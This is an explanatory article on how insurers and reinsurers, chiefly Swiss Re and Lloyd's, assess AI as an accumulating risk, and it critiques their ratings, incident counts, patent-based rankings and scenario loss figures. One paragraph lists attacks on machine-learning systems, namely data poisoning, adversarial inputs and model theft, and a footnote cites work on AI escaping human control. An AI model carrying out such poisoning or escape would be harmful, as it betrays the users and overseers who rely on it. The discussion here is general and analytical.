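# How insurers and reinsurers assess artificial intelligence as an accumulating risk

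## What is an emerging-risk report, and how does an insurer count losses?

Insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) publish regular reports on emerging risks, which are new or changing risks that are hard to quantify and could cause large losses. Since about 2017, these reports have increasingly covered artificial intelligence. They raise concerns that existing policies cover AI losses that insurers did not price in, that one fault in a widely used system could bring many claims at once, and that AI will make cyber events larger. These concerns are all about how losses add up across an insurer's policies, and they are hard to judge without some idea of how insurers normally count those losses.

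A policyholder pays a premium, and in return the insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of damage that occur during the contract, up to a maximum called the policy limit. When damage occurs, the policyholder makes a claim. The insurer has to set the premium in advance and learns what the policy cost only after the contract has expired.

A line of business is a class of insurance, such as motor or fire. Six lines come up again and again in what insurers write about AI:

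- General liability pays when a business injures other people or damages their property.
- Professional indemnity, which Americans call errors and omissions, pays when bad advice or faulty professional work costs a client money.
- Directors' and officers' liability pays for claims against the people who run a company over how they ran it.
- Product liability pays for harm from a defective product.
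- Cyber insurance pays for the costs of hacking and data theft, and often of computer outages.
- Property insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own buildings and equipment, and commonly for income lost while they are out of use.

One mishap can lead to claims under several types of insurance. If diagnostic software misreads scans, patients may sue the hospital, the hospital may sue the software company, and the software company's shareholders may sue its directors.

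### Pooling, and where it fails

Insurance works because the total of many separate losses is much easier to predict than any one of them. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Property and Casualty Insurers Manage Risk?* (2015) uses the example of 100,000 insured drivers. If each has a 5% chance of an accident this year, whatever happens to the others, the insurer should expect 5,000 accidents. The number would fall outside 4,800 to 5,200 in fewer than one year in 200. With only 100 drivers, the insurer should expect five accidents, but two or nine would not be surprising.

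Real motor insurance comes close to this. One driver's crash does not make another's more likely, and most crashes are cheap. In 2010, only 2% of American payouts exceeded $300,000.

The crucial assumption is that the losses are independent. A hurricane damages all the houses in its path, so an insurer that sells ten times as many policies on the same stretch of coast has ten times as much to pay in a bad year. Such losses are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together, and selling more policies does not average them out. Hurricane Katrina did more than $108 billion of damage in 2005. According to the Chicago Fed, private insurers covered about $43 billion of it and the federal flood programme another $25.8 billion, which left more than a third uninsured. The total damage is called the economic loss, and the part that insurers pay is the insured loss. Headlines about AI risk often give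 the economic loss, which is the larger of the two.

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of exposure to a single cause of loss across many policies. They can track hurricane exposure on a map, but exposure through shared technology is harder to see. Ivan Gonzalez, who heads the corporate insurance arm of the reinsurer Swiss Re, said in September 2026 that a company can look well diversified until someone notices that its suppliers, technology vendors and customers all depend on the same infrastructure (Reuters, *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*).

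Insurers manage accumulation mainly through reinsurance. In a proportional contract, an insurer might pass 10% of its premiums on a group of policies to a reinsurer, which then pays 10% of the losses. In a non-proportional contract, the reinsurer pays only for losses above a threshold. The Chicago Fed gives the example of a Californian fire insurer that bears the first $10 million of losses from a bad wildfire season, while five reinsurers cover the next $100 million in layers of $20 million each. Insurers with concentrated portfolios rely heavily on reinsurance. In 2013 Florida Peninsula, which sold almost nothing but home insurance in Florida, passed 58% of its premiums to reinsurers. Travelers, which insured people and firms in every American state, passed on 7.7%.

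Reinsurance grew out of correlated losses. Swiss Re's *The essential guide to reinsurance* traces the first independent reinsurer, Cologne Re, to the Hamburg fire of 1842, which local insurers' reserves could not cover, and Swiss Re to an 1861 fire in the Swiss town of Glarus. A reinsurer survives such events by holding risks from around the world. It can cover earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida with less capital than two local insurers would need, because the two disasters are independent. That reasoning would not apply to a fault in software that firms in both places use.

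### Return periods and the 1-in-200-year loss

Insurers have too few past claims from rare disasters to average, so they simulate the disasters. *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes*, by Shane Latchman, then at the catastrophe-modelling company AIR Worldwide, describes the method for hurricanes. A computer uses historical hurricane records to generate 10,000 possible versions of the coming year, some with no hurricane and some with several. For each version, the model calculates the damage to the buildings the insurer covers, applies the policy terms and adds up the insurer's losses. The modeller then sorts the 10,000 yearly totals from largest to smallest.

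The 100th largest total is a loss that 100 of the 10,000 versions reach or exceed, so its yearly probability is 1%. Insurers call that a 1-in-100-year loss, or a loss with a return period of 100 years. The 40th largest has a yearly probability of 0.4% and a return period of 250 years. An exceedance curve plots all these points to show the yearly probability that losses exceed each amount. In Latchman's illustration, the 1-in-250-year loss is $10 million, with a range from $7 million to $19 million, because similar buildings suffer different damage in the same wind. That uncertainty remains even though hurricanes are among the best-studied catastrophes.

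Return periods are easy to misread. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 9.6% chance of occurring at least once in ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The chance is the same that at least one of ten unrelated perils, each with a 1-in-100 chance per year, will occur in a single year, which is why "once in a century" losses seem so frequent. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), written for people who work in the Lloyd's insurance market in London, compares this to rolling ten hundred-sided dice instead of one.

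Insurers also cannot add return-period losses together. In the guide's worked example, the 1-in-100-year loss is about 11,000 for Californian earthquakes and about 12,500 for American hurricanes. The 1-in-100-year loss for the two combined is only about 13,500, because the worst years for one are seldom the worst for the other. If a common cause drove both, the combined figure would rise towards the sum of 23,500.

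The guide acknowledges that models are weakest at the far end of the curve, where simulated events are few. It says the only sensible answer to what the worst case might be is "total loss". It also says "there is no such thing as an n-year event", because a return period applies to a given size of loss in a particular portfolio. A violent hurricane that skims the coast can cost less than a milder one that drives inland. The same caution applies to return periods for imagined AI disasters, which have no record comparable to the hurricane data going back to about 1850.

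European law uses one point on the curve to set how much capital an insurer must hold. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), usually known as Solvency II, an insurer should hold enough to have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next twelve months, which means ruin in no more than one case in 200. The test covers investment losses and operational failures as well as claims.

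The directive's stated reasons for choosing 200 are to promote good risk management and to bring the legal requirement into line with existing industry practice. The number is therefore a convention about how much safety policyholders should get. *LCM forecast returns*, a set of instructions from Lloyd's to firms in its market, keeps the 1-in-200-year loss as the measure of catastrophe risk for 2027.

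The article that defines the capital requirement, which the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, reproduces in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, obliges insurers to take account of "all quantifiable risks". That phrase matters a good deal for AI. If a risk has no loss record and no accepted model, an insurer can quantify it only by judgement. The directive partly allows for this, since its preamble accepts that some risks can be properly addressed only through good governance rather than capital. Emerging-risk reports come from the governance side of the business.

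### How Swiss Re compiles SONAR

Definitions of an emerging risk vary. Swiss Re (2013), in its first public report on the subject, applied the term to any new or changing risk that is hard to quantify and might seriously affect both society and insurers. Two years later, Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the company described emerging risks as those whose potential business impact is "not yet sufficiently taken into account". Lloyd's definition, quoted in Insurance Day's *Something wicked this way comes?*, covers issues that insurers may not have fully understood or allowed for in their policy terms, prices, reserves or capital. Under the later definitions, whether a risk is emerging depends partly on how well insurers have accounted for it. Swiss Re made the same point in 2013, when it wrote that emerging risks are in many cases already on insurers' books.

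Swiss Re's series is named after the tool behind it, SONAR (Systematic Observation of Notions Associated with Risk). The company began looking for early signs of new risks in the late 1990s, according to the Geneva Association (2015), an insurance industry think tank, and has published the results since 2013. Swiss Re's *SONAR* web page describes an internal crowdsourcing platform where underwriters (the people who decide which risks to accept, and at what price), client managers and risk experts post what they have noticed and comment on each other's entries. Specialists then group these signals and judge how they might affect the business. They also use material from outside researchers and scanning software, according to Swiss Re's *Emerging risks*, and investigate selected topics in depth.

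Each published theme gets an impact rating, a time horizon and a note of the most exposed line of business. The 2013 edition covered 27 topics, most of them of medium impact, with horizons of one to three years, four to ten, or more than ten. In the 2025 edition, Swiss Re (2025) picked eight emerging risks, including extreme heat (high impact, short term) and ultra-processed foods (low impact, medium term). It also scored each risk from 0 to 4 for its effect on areas of the business such as property and casualty (casualty is mostly liability insurance).

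An exceedance curve needs probabilities and sums of money. These scales provide neither, so a SONAR theme cannot be plotted on one. In 2013 a topic could be rated "high" because of reputational or regulatory consequences, or "significant stakeholder concern", even if no large claims were expected. The ratings are useful as a record of what well-placed people inside a reinsurer think could matter, but they do not estimate losses.

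The timing also deserves some scepticism. Swiss Re's 2013 report placed runaway inflation with surging bond yields among its three topics of highest concern, with a timeframe of one to three years. Inflation in rich economies stayed low until 2021. Swiss Re had told readers to treat the report as an early-warning system rather than a forecast, and had said that some topics might never materialise. That warning is fair, but it means very little in the report could count as a mistake.

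Swiss Re also cautions that its published themes don't cover the full range of emerging risks, either for the industry or for Swiss Re itself. It left climate change and gene technology out of the first edition because it considered that the industry was already dealing with them, and by 2025 it repeated an old theme only if there had been significant developments. Swiss Re may therefore take a topic very seriously even if the topic is missing from an edition. Two of the seven earlier high-impact themes listed at the back of the 2025 edition are about AI.

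In the small print of that edition, Swiss Re states that the contents should not be taken as its position in "any ongoing or future dispute". This is presumably meant for coverage disputes, in which a policyholder might quote the report against the company.

### Who else writes these reports, and what they sell

Swiss Re has a commercial interest in the subject, because readers who conclude that digital risk is growing are more likely to buy cover and to pay more for it. In a press release of July 2026, its research arm, the Swiss Re Institute (2026), wrote that investment in AI and other infrastructure was creating "entirely new pools of risk" and that insurance had a vital role in pricing them. The company could use more demand for cyber insurance. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) records static take-up among customers and a fourth year of falling prices.

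Swiss Re's commercial interest probably affects which themes it publicises, and in what tone, more than which ones its specialists find. The company loses money when it underestimates a risk and loses business to rivals when it exaggerates one, and it ran its early-warning work for years before publishing any of it.

Lloyd's is in a different position because it is a marketplace where separate groups of investors, called syndicates, do the underwriting. It had 87 syndicates in 2012, when CSaP, a Cambridge policy centre, described a central team at Lloyd's whose job was to watch accumulation across the market and alert it to emerging risks. A central body has good reason to stop the syndicates from all taking on the same hidden exposure. It also has reason to advertise Lloyd's as the place to insure new risks.

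Large insurers that sell directly to companies tend to publish surveys. Allianz Commercial ranked corporate concerns for 2026 by asking 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories. *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reports that the French insurer AXA ranked AI first, above climate change. Such rankings measure worry and don't estimate how large the losses would be, and respondents may well have read other insurers' reports.

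Brokers arrange insurance for clients and usually earn commission on it, so they gain when a client decides that its current policies have gaps. The incentive to point out gaps is strongest for specialist insurers that sell affirmative AI cover, meaning policies that expressly cover specified kinds of AI loss. Such a firm may be right that ordinary policies leave AI losses uncovered, but the claim also promotes its own product. An insurer's admission that it cannot price a risk deserves more weight, because the insurer loses a sale as a result.

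Supervisors don't sell insurance. They want insurers to stay solvent, so they focus on the companies they oversee. The *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), makes the effect of AI on insurers' own cyber resilience one of its main themes for the year. Actuarial societies, the professional bodies of the people who calculate premiums and reserves, don't sell insurance either, but many of their members work for companies that do, and the profession gains if new risks turn out to need actuaries.

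These publishers also borrow from one another. Swiss Re's first SONAR report drew on a list of risks kept by the CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, and Allianz's experts contribute to the Forum. When several reports name the same AI risk, some of that agreement comes from people who have already shared information.

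## What have Swiss Re's reports said about AI?

In 2017 Swiss Re treated AI as a subject for future legislation. By 2026 it described AI as one of the main points through which problems in one part of the economy could spread to the others. Over the same period, its evidence shifted from the judgement of in-house experts to counts of news stories, patents and passages in company filings. With one small exception, none of that evidence comes from insurance claims over harm that AI caused, so the counts add less to the experts' earlier judgement than they seem to.

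### SONAR from 2017 to 2024

The 2017 edition of SONAR listed 20 emerging risks. According to Insurance Journal (2017), Swiss Re's experts thought the largest short-term dangers were reduced market access, regulatory fragmentation, the return of inflation and the accumulation of risk in cloud computing. They classed legislation affecting AI as a longer-term risk, along with water stress and underestimated infectious diseases. Covid-19 emerged less than three years later, so the classification did not reliably predict timing.

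New legislation matters to a liability insurer because it can make policyholders legally responsible for harm that nobody could have sued over when the insurer set the premium. In hindsight, though, Swiss Re's item on cloud computing is closer to the later worry about AI, because a cloud provider rents computing power to thousands of companies and one outage can stop many of them at once. Swiss Re listed cloud computing and AI as separate risks for several years.

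The 2023 SONAR report included an article on AI security, "AI getting hacked – systemic vulnerabilities of a booming technology". Swiss Re Institute's *Tech-tonic shifts* (2024) later cited it for the point that AI gives criminals new openings. Machine-learning systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Attackers can slip false examples into a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning, or feed a finished model inputs that cause it to give wrong answers. They can also steal the model or reconstruct private data from it. The word "systemic" presumably refers to accumulation, since companies that use the same model share its weaknesses.

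SONAR 2024 gave AI much more prominence. In the foreword, Patrick Raaflaub, Swiss Re's chief risk officer, described an "age of poly-crisis" in which one crisis feeds the next (Carrier Management, 2024). Of the edition's 13 themes, Swiss Re named AI and natural catastrophes as the two that could hit businesses and insurers hardest within three years, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI, Natural Catastrophes Identified As Most Pressing Emerging Risks* (2024). Insurance Portal noted that the edition also covered dependence on big technology companies, but again separately from AI.

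The article behind the high rating, Swiss Re's *AI – unintended insurance impacts*, is short and mostly about contracts. Swiss Re observed that policies at the time did not mention, limit or exclude AI risks. It thought a single policy was unlikely to cover every kind of AI failure, which leaves AI losses to fall on whichever existing policies happen to cover them. Insurers had already seen this with "silent cyber", when hacking losses fell under policies written for other risks. Swiss Re wanted them to look for "silent AI" in their policies before the claims came in.

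Its practical advice was to use scenarios, in which an insurer imagines a particular AI failure and works through a fixed set of questions about how its current policy wordings would apply. In one real case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a bereaved customer wrong information about fares. When the customer took the airline to a tribunal, the airline tried to blame the chatbot and lost. (Swiss Re Institute places the case in an American court, but the tribunal was Canadian.) An insurer using this case as a scenario would ask whether the airline's professional indemnity policy counts a chatbot's answer as professional advice, whether the airline could recover anything from the software supplier, and what would happen if the chatbot gave 50,000 customers the same wrong answer.

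A scenario exercise like this helps insurers find unclear policy wording and roughly estimate the loss from one imagined event, but it doesn't tell them how likely that event is. Swiss Re conceded that some of its assumptions about AI might prove wrong or incomplete because the technology and its regulation were changing quickly, and argued that insurers should start the discussion anyway.

A footnote in the article cites "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues about dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons and systems that escape human control. The footnote is attached to a sentence saying that generative AI brings benefits "but also risks", and the article doesn't discuss the paper further. The article also takes a definition of harm from the draft of the European Union's AI Act that includes psychological and societal harm, but discusses only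 harm that a policy might pay for. That scope is reasonable for an article about insurance policies, but it means that the high rating in SONAR 2024 is not a judgement, favourable or unfavourable, on catastrophic AI risk in Hendrycks's sense.

### How *Tech-tonic shifts* ranks industries

In May 2024, a month before that edition came out, Swiss Re Institute tried to quantify AI risk in *Tech-tonic shifts*. The report ranks ten industries by AI risk, first for 2024–25 and then for 2032–34, and describes its method in enough detail for readers to test it.

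They began by sorting AI risk into six categories:

- bias or unfairness
- cyber attacks on AI systems, or with their help
- failure to perform as intended
- lack of ethics, accountability and transparency
- infringement of intellectual property
- breaches of privacy

Swiss Re left out legal and regulatory risk and people's overdependence on AI because it considered these unpredictable and less directly relevant to insurance. This is a little odd, given that its 2017 report had singled out AI legislation.

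The analysts next gave each industry a probability score. They took 13,398 AI incidents from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor has collected incidents from the world's news media since 2014. The analysts used text-mining software to sort the incidents by industry and risk category, then used each industry's share as a proxy for its probability of having an incident. IT services had by far the largest share, at 55%.

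Severity was harder to estimate. Actuaries normally define it as the average size of a loss, but the analysts had no body of AI losses to average, so they used American non-life insurance losses of every kind for 2022. They divided harm into physical injury, property damage, cyber incidents, reputational damage, and business interruption with other economic losses, then weighted each type by its share of the 2022 total. Where the data didn't match these types directly, healthcare and personal accident losses stood in for physical injury, liability losses for reputational damage, and all remaining losses for business interruption and other economic losses. In effect, an industry scores high on severity if its AI incidents tend to involve the types of harm that account for the largest share of American insurance losses.

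For the future ranking, the analysts used patents instead of news stories. They collected 41,742 AI patents from January 2022 to March 2024, using 22 technology terms and a set of industry keywords, and used software to classify the risks each invention might bring. They assumed that inventions take eight to ten years to mature. Finally, they put the probability and severity scores on a common scale and ranked the industries by the average of the two.

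| Industry | Overall rank, 2024–25 | Probability, severity | Overall rank, 2032–34 | Probability, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 1 | 1, 5 | 4 | 2, 7 |
| Energy and utilities | 2 | 9, 1 | 3 | 3, 5 |
| Health and pharmaceuticals | 3 | 6, 2 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Other services | 4 | 4, 3 | 10 | 9, 9 |
| Mobility and transport | 5 | 5, 6 | 2 | 5, 2 |
| Finance and insurance | 6 | 7, 4 | 7 | 6, 8 |
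| Government and education | 7 | 2, 8 | 6 | 10, 3 |
| Manufacturing | 8 | 8, 7 | 8 | 7, 4 |
| Media and communications | 9 | 3, 9 | 5 | 4, 10 |
| Agriculture, food and beverages | 10 | 10, 10 | 9 | 8, 6 |

Swiss Re Institute said health rises to first place because AI could take over many medical tasks and errors there could injure people. Transport rises because of self-driving cars. Across all industries, the share of risk from AI systems performing badly grows from 12% to 29%, while the share from poor ethics and accountability falls from 38% to 18%.

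These explanations are plausible, but the detailed scores don't always match them. Energy has the highest current severity of any industry, which Swiss Re Institute attributes to the critical nature of infrastructure. Yet energy's largest severity score is for intellectual property (41.2), about twice its score for performance failure (20.4). Its score for cyber incidents is only 0.2, although the same publication lists several famous attacks on energy companies, including Colonial Pipeline. It would therefore be unwise to read energy's place in the severity ranking as a measure of the harm from power cuts. Other industries' scores are also hard to explain. The intellectual property score for health is three times that for media, whose copyright disputes the text discusses at greatest length, and performance failure scores higher in agriculture and food (26.5) than in energy or transport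 (20.7). Perhaps some combinations of industry and risk contain so few incidents that a few unusual cases determine the score.

Another problem is that the weights are based on total losses, which combine how often claims occur with how large they are. A million claims of $1,000 and ten claims of $100 million both total $1 billion, so they would give a type of harm the same weight, but only the ten large claims would worry a reinsurer. American healthcare costs, which are high for reasons unrelated to AI, also directly raise the weight for physical injury.

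Averaging is also a strange way to combine the two scores. An actuary multiplies the frequency of losses by their average size to get the expected cost. Suppose one industry scores 1.0 for probability and 0.1 for severity, while another scores 0.5 for both. The first ranks higher if the scores are averaged (0.55 against 0.5) but lower if they are multiplied (0.1 against 0.25). Averaging therefore favours industries with one extreme score, such as IT services and energy today.

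The patents show where inventors expect to make money, which is some guide to where companies will use AI but a poor guide to crime. Swiss Re Institute acknowledged that its cyber scores were low partly because the forward-looking data don't cover illegal activity, and partly because there had been few attacks on AI systems to learn from. It added that the risk could be significantly higher if criminals came to target AI as they target other software. Inventors must also have filed many of the patent applications before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because patent offices often take two years or more to decide on an application.

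Swiss Re had already helped a start-up, Armilla, launch a warranty on the performance of AI models in 2023, a product in the category that the forecast favours. That is no reason to think the analysts distorted the numbers, and their prediction that performance risk will grow is sensible anyway.

The method's bigger limitation for assessing accumulation is that it scores each industry separately. If hospitals, banks and carmakers all used the same faulty model, the ranking would treat their losses as unrelated. On the last page of their conclusions, the analysts warned that AI losses that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude could build up unnoticed across an insurer's portfolio, and they promised a separate publication on the issue.

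*Tech-tonic shifts* also contains the exception to the lack of claims data. Swiss Re had worked with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to compare the taxis' insurance claims with those of human drivers. In 3.8 million miles without a human driver, Waymo had no bodily injury claims. At the human average of 1.11 per million miles, it would have had about four. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none by chance about one time in 70. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers.

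This comparison works because Waymo knew how many miles its cars had driven, so claims could be measured per mile. It is good evidence about everyday accidents, but much weaker evidence about a faulty software update that reaches every car on the same day. A fleet that is safer per mile than human drivers can still cause larger losses on its worst day. The same publication names network outages and cyber attacks as new risks for connected cars.

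### Incident counts in SONAR 2025

In the 2025 edition, Swiss Re moved AI out of the emerging risks and into a group of "structural risks", meaning trends that already shape the insurance market. The passage was headed "Digital technology: mostly a liability insurance story" and had a high impact rating. AI still appeared in emerging-risk themes on deepfakes that help people defraud insurers (high impact) and on shortages of skilled staff as companies automate (medium impact).

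Swiss Re stressed liability because the number of lawsuits was growing. Recent ones alleged copyright infringement and defamation, and some concerned large language models such as ChatGPT. Swiss Re thought these cases might add to social inflation, the insurers' term for growth in liability claims beyond what economic causes can explain. It estimated that social inflation accounted for 57% of the growth in American liability claims over the previous decade. Legislation had looked distant in 2017, but Swiss Re could now point to the European Union's Product Liability Directive, which makes mass lawsuits easier by changing the burden of proof in complex digital and AI cases.

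Swiss Re's figures come from the AI Incident Database, which is a public catalogue, and from a database of AI lawsuits. Swiss Re counted 140 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, a rise of 66%, and attributed a third of them to failures of AI systems. The share involving bias and discrimination had fallen over the years, while the share involving malicious use had risen.

None of this measures insured losses. An incident costs an insurer money only if someone suffers a financial loss, a policy covers it, and the policyholder makes a claim. A fake video of a politician can enter the database without any of these things happening. Conversely, a bank might quietly settle with customers over a faulty lending model and recover the money from its insurer without any journalist hearing of it. One of Swiss Re's charts could confuse readers on this point. Its title refers to each category's "share of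 total losses", but the sources listed beneath it are the two databases of incidents and lawsuits, and the text describes the figures as shares of incidents.

The 66% rise in incidents also doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous. Use of generative AI grew quickly between 2023 and 2024, so incidents per user could have fallen. The totals also depend heavily on what the compilers count as an incident. The OECD's monitor, the source for *Tech-tonic shifts*, recorded more than 13,000 in about ten years. At that average rate, it would record more incidents in three months than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2024.

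The databases are more useful as a source of real cases for the scenario tests that Swiss Re had recommended a year earlier. Swiss Re wrote in 2025 that insurers had yet to settle what to cover, what to exclude and what standard wording to use, so the tests could still inform those decisions.

### What the 2026 reports add

SONAR usually comes out around June, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. Swiss Re has continued to write about emerging risks in separate articles. In one on supply chains, it warned of hidden concentrations that insurers may discover only after a loss, because many companies lack the data to map their own suppliers and infrastructure.

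Swiss Re Institute's first 2026 report on AI was *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape*, part of its sigma series on insurance economics. Much of it concerns the boom in AI investment. According to Global Reinsurance's account of the analysis, spending on AI accounted for as much as half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although AI's direct contribution to output was still limited. Swiss Re Institute thought markets would probably sort winners from losers gradually rather than crash.

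Swiss Re expected new data centres and power plants to raise demand for insurance in the near term. It thought AI might later shrink some industries and enlarge others, which would shift demand more than increase it. By November it was more optimistic, and estimated that investment in data centres and renewable energy could bring in about $200 billion of premiums by 2030, according to VietnamPlus' *Những điểm dễ tổn thương của kinh tế toàn cầu*.

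The sigma report also listed risks beyond liability insurance, including cyber losses, fraud, intellectual property disputes and "non-physical business interruption", which is income lost when a service stops working without physical damage. It described the growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of accumulation. This connected the 2017 concern about cloud services with the concern about AI, and suggested that treating AI as "mostly a liability insurance story" was too narrow.

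In September 2026 Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics (LSE) published *The age of interconnected risks*, which tries to measure how risks connect. As El Español's *La IA o los desastres naturales multiplican los riesgos económicos* (2026) noted, it uses the annual reports, known as 10-Ks, that companies listed in the United States must file with the securities regulator. Each 10-K has a section on what might go wrong for the business. The paper compares filings from early 2019 and February 2026 for 91 companies in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American firms by revenue.

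*Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital* (Martin Hinton, 2026) gives the clearest account of the method. A large language model sorted the risks in each filing into categories. The researchers then mapped the causal links the companies themselves drew between those risks, leaving out regulatory and compliance risk. For example, an airline's statement that a cyber attack could ground its flights and damage its reputation would link cyber risk to operations and to reputation. The average number of links rose by 24% between 2019 and 2026, and AI became one of the most connected points on the map.

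The share of companies that disclosed risks from AI and new technology also rose from 40% to 69%, the fastest rise of any category. Companies newly disclosing these risks included retailers, airlines, drug companies and food producers. Swiss Re's press release, *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken* (2026), put the increase at around 30%, and Reuters repeated the figure. The rise is 29 percentage points, or more than 70% in relative terms.

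The 24% figure also changed meaning as people repeated it. Beinsure's *Global Risks Grow More Connected Across Finance, AI & Infrastructure* (2026) correctly described it as a rise in the average number of connections between disclosed risks. Two months later, VietnamPlus reported that the level of risk linkage among large corporations had risen by 24%. Readers could take this to mean that companies had become more dependent on one another, but the researchers had counted causal statements in documents.

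The number of those statements can rise even if nothing in the world changes. A filing that covers ten kinds of risk has 45 possible pairs to link, and one that covers eleven has 55, or 22% more. If 29% of companies added AI to a list of ten, the average number of possible pairs would rise by about 6%, and adding other new topics would raise it further. Companies draw only some of the possible links, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate, but longer lists probably account for part of the 24%.

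Companies also have legal reasons to lengthen the list of risks in their 10-Ks. Shareholders sometimes sue when a share price falls, and a company that warned of the danger beforehand is in a stronger position, so lawyers tend to add risks and seldom remove them. A retailer's first mention of AI may mean that it now relies on the technology or, equally, that its lawyers added the risk after reading a competitor's filing.

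Researchers who have studied these documents for other purposes are similarly cautious. Lanzolla and Tsanakas (2024), in *Antecedents of Risk Convergence*, used the risk sections of insurers' and banks' 10-Ks from 2006 to 2018 to measure what managers were paying attention to. The title of the published version, Fang's *Shared exposures or management fashions* (2025), names two rival explanations for why companies come to write about the same risks. Either could explain Swiss Re's finding on AI. AI has spread to airlines and food companies, and these firms are unlikely to warn their shareholders about a technology they expect to ignore, but the filings can't show how much of the increase is due to exposure and how much to fashion.

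Jón Daníelsson, who directs the LSE's Systemic Risk Centre, made a better argument that AI could spread shocks. In the press release he argued that if institutions use similar models and respond at machine speed, a manageable shock could become systemic before anybody had time to react. For instance, if many banks' models responded to the same signal by selling the same assets, each sale would push prices down and prompt the next. This argument doesn't depend on what companies write in their 10-Ks. How much it matters depends on how similar the models are and how much freedom institutions give them to act, and annual filings reveal little about either.

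According to Hinton, Swiss Re and the LSE also wrote in the report that systemic risks such as "extreme cyber accumulation" by definition exceed what the private sector can carry, which is an unusual statement for a reinsurer to make. Swiss Re may lose some business by saying so, but it could also benefit. If governments agreed to pay for the most extreme losses, private insurers could sell cover for the smaller ones with less fear of ruin.

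## What do the Lloyd's scenario studies estimate, and how?

Lloyd's has estimated the losses from hypothetical disasters, whereas Swiss Re's reports mostly rate AI risks or count mentions of them. In October 2023, Lloyd's (2023) announced that a cyber attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. That figure measures lost economic output rather than insurance claims, and it assumes that the attack happens. Lloyd's does not appear to have published a comparable figure for an AI disaster. The closest equivalent is a small survey of underwriters' opinions.

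Lloyd's is a market of syndicates, and companies called managing agents run them. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) counted 57 managing agents in August 2026. A central body, the Corporation of Lloyd's, oversees the market, while the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) works on behalf of the agents. Between them they produce three things that people easily confuse:

- Systemic risk scenarios are public studies that Lloyd's made with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They estimate what a global disaster would cost the world economy.
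- Realistic Disaster Scenarios are compulsory exercises in which each syndicate works out what a given disaster would cost it.
- The LMA's surveys collect the opinions of people who work in the market.

The $3.5 trillion estimate comes from a systemic risk scenario. Lloyd's says these studies neither replace nor inform the compulsory exercises, so the estimate does not directly affect how much capital a syndicate holds.

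### How a payments attack comes to cost $3.5 trillion

The model starts from a baseline forecast of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), assuming no attack. The economic loss is the GDP that the attack removes from that baseline over five years.

Suppose a country expects to produce 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 over the next five years, or 520 in total. After an attack, it produces 96, 100, 103, 106 and 108, or 513. The loss is 7, about 1.3% of the expected total. More than 40% of that loss comes after the first year, so the assumed recovery matters almost as much as the initial shock.

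Lloyd's solar storm study, *Counting the economic cost*, describes the steps more fully. The modellers judged how exposed each city was and how well each country's infrastructure would hold up. They based the size of the GDP shock on past events, scenario modelling and expert opinion. In the mildest version GDP stabilises within two years, and in the two worse versions it takes up to four years to recover. The whole series covers 277 cities and 107 countries, according to *Building global resilience against systemic risk*.

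For the payments attack, Lloyd's modelled three severities, which it calls major, severe and extreme, and gave them probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. The major attack costs $2.2 trillion and the extreme one $16 trillion. The announcement leaves out the cost of the severe attack, but the other numbers imply about $9.1 trillion. The headline figure is the average of the three, weighted by probability:

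(3.32 × $2.2tn + 0.50 × $9.1tn + 0.12 × $16tn) ÷ (3.32 + 0.50 + 0.12) ≈ $3.5tn

The major attack carries 84% of the weight, so the average is far below $16 trillion. If better security halved the probability of the major attack and changed nothing else, the world would be safer, but the average would rise to about $4.4 trillion because the two worse attacks would carry more of the weight.

Lloyd's also gives an expected loss, which doesn't have this problem. It is the $3.5 trillion multiplied by the combined probability of 3.94%, or about $140 billion. Halving the probability of the major attack would cut it to roughly $100 billion. The expected loss is the better figure for comparing one risk with another, though the announcement's title includes only the $3.5 trillion.

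It is unclear whether the $140 billion is a yearly figure. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as the chance of the event in the next five years, but labels them "1 in 30-year", "1 in 200-year" and "1 in 1,000 year", which fits yearly probabilities. A 3.32% chance over five years would be roughly a 1-in-150-year event. The glossary on the methodology page also defines probability over five years, but gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. The scenario's average loss is $140 billion a year if the probabilities are yearly, and about $28 billion a year if they cover five years.

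### What the figure means for insurers

"Economic loss" here means lost GDP, whereas an insurer would normally use the term for all the damage an event does. The two can differ a good deal. If a fire destroys a warehouse, the owner loses the building, but replacing it adds to GDP.

The $3.5 trillion is also not an estimate of what insurers would pay, because many of the affected businesses would have no cyber insurance and others would have losses above their policy limits or outside their policy terms. Lloyd's compared the figure with worldwide cyber premiums of just over $9 billion in 2022, but the figure covers five years of lost output and the premiums cover only one year. Claims can also far exceed premiums in a bad year.

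The expected loss is a fairer figure to compare with premiums. Even on the $28 billion reading, insuring this one scenario in full would cost about three times as much each year as the world paid for cyber cover in 2022. Bruce Carnegie-Brown, then Lloyd's chairman, concluded that the risk was too substantial for one sector to face alone, and Swiss Re and the LSE reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest here, since its market takes more than a fifth of the world's cyber premiums.

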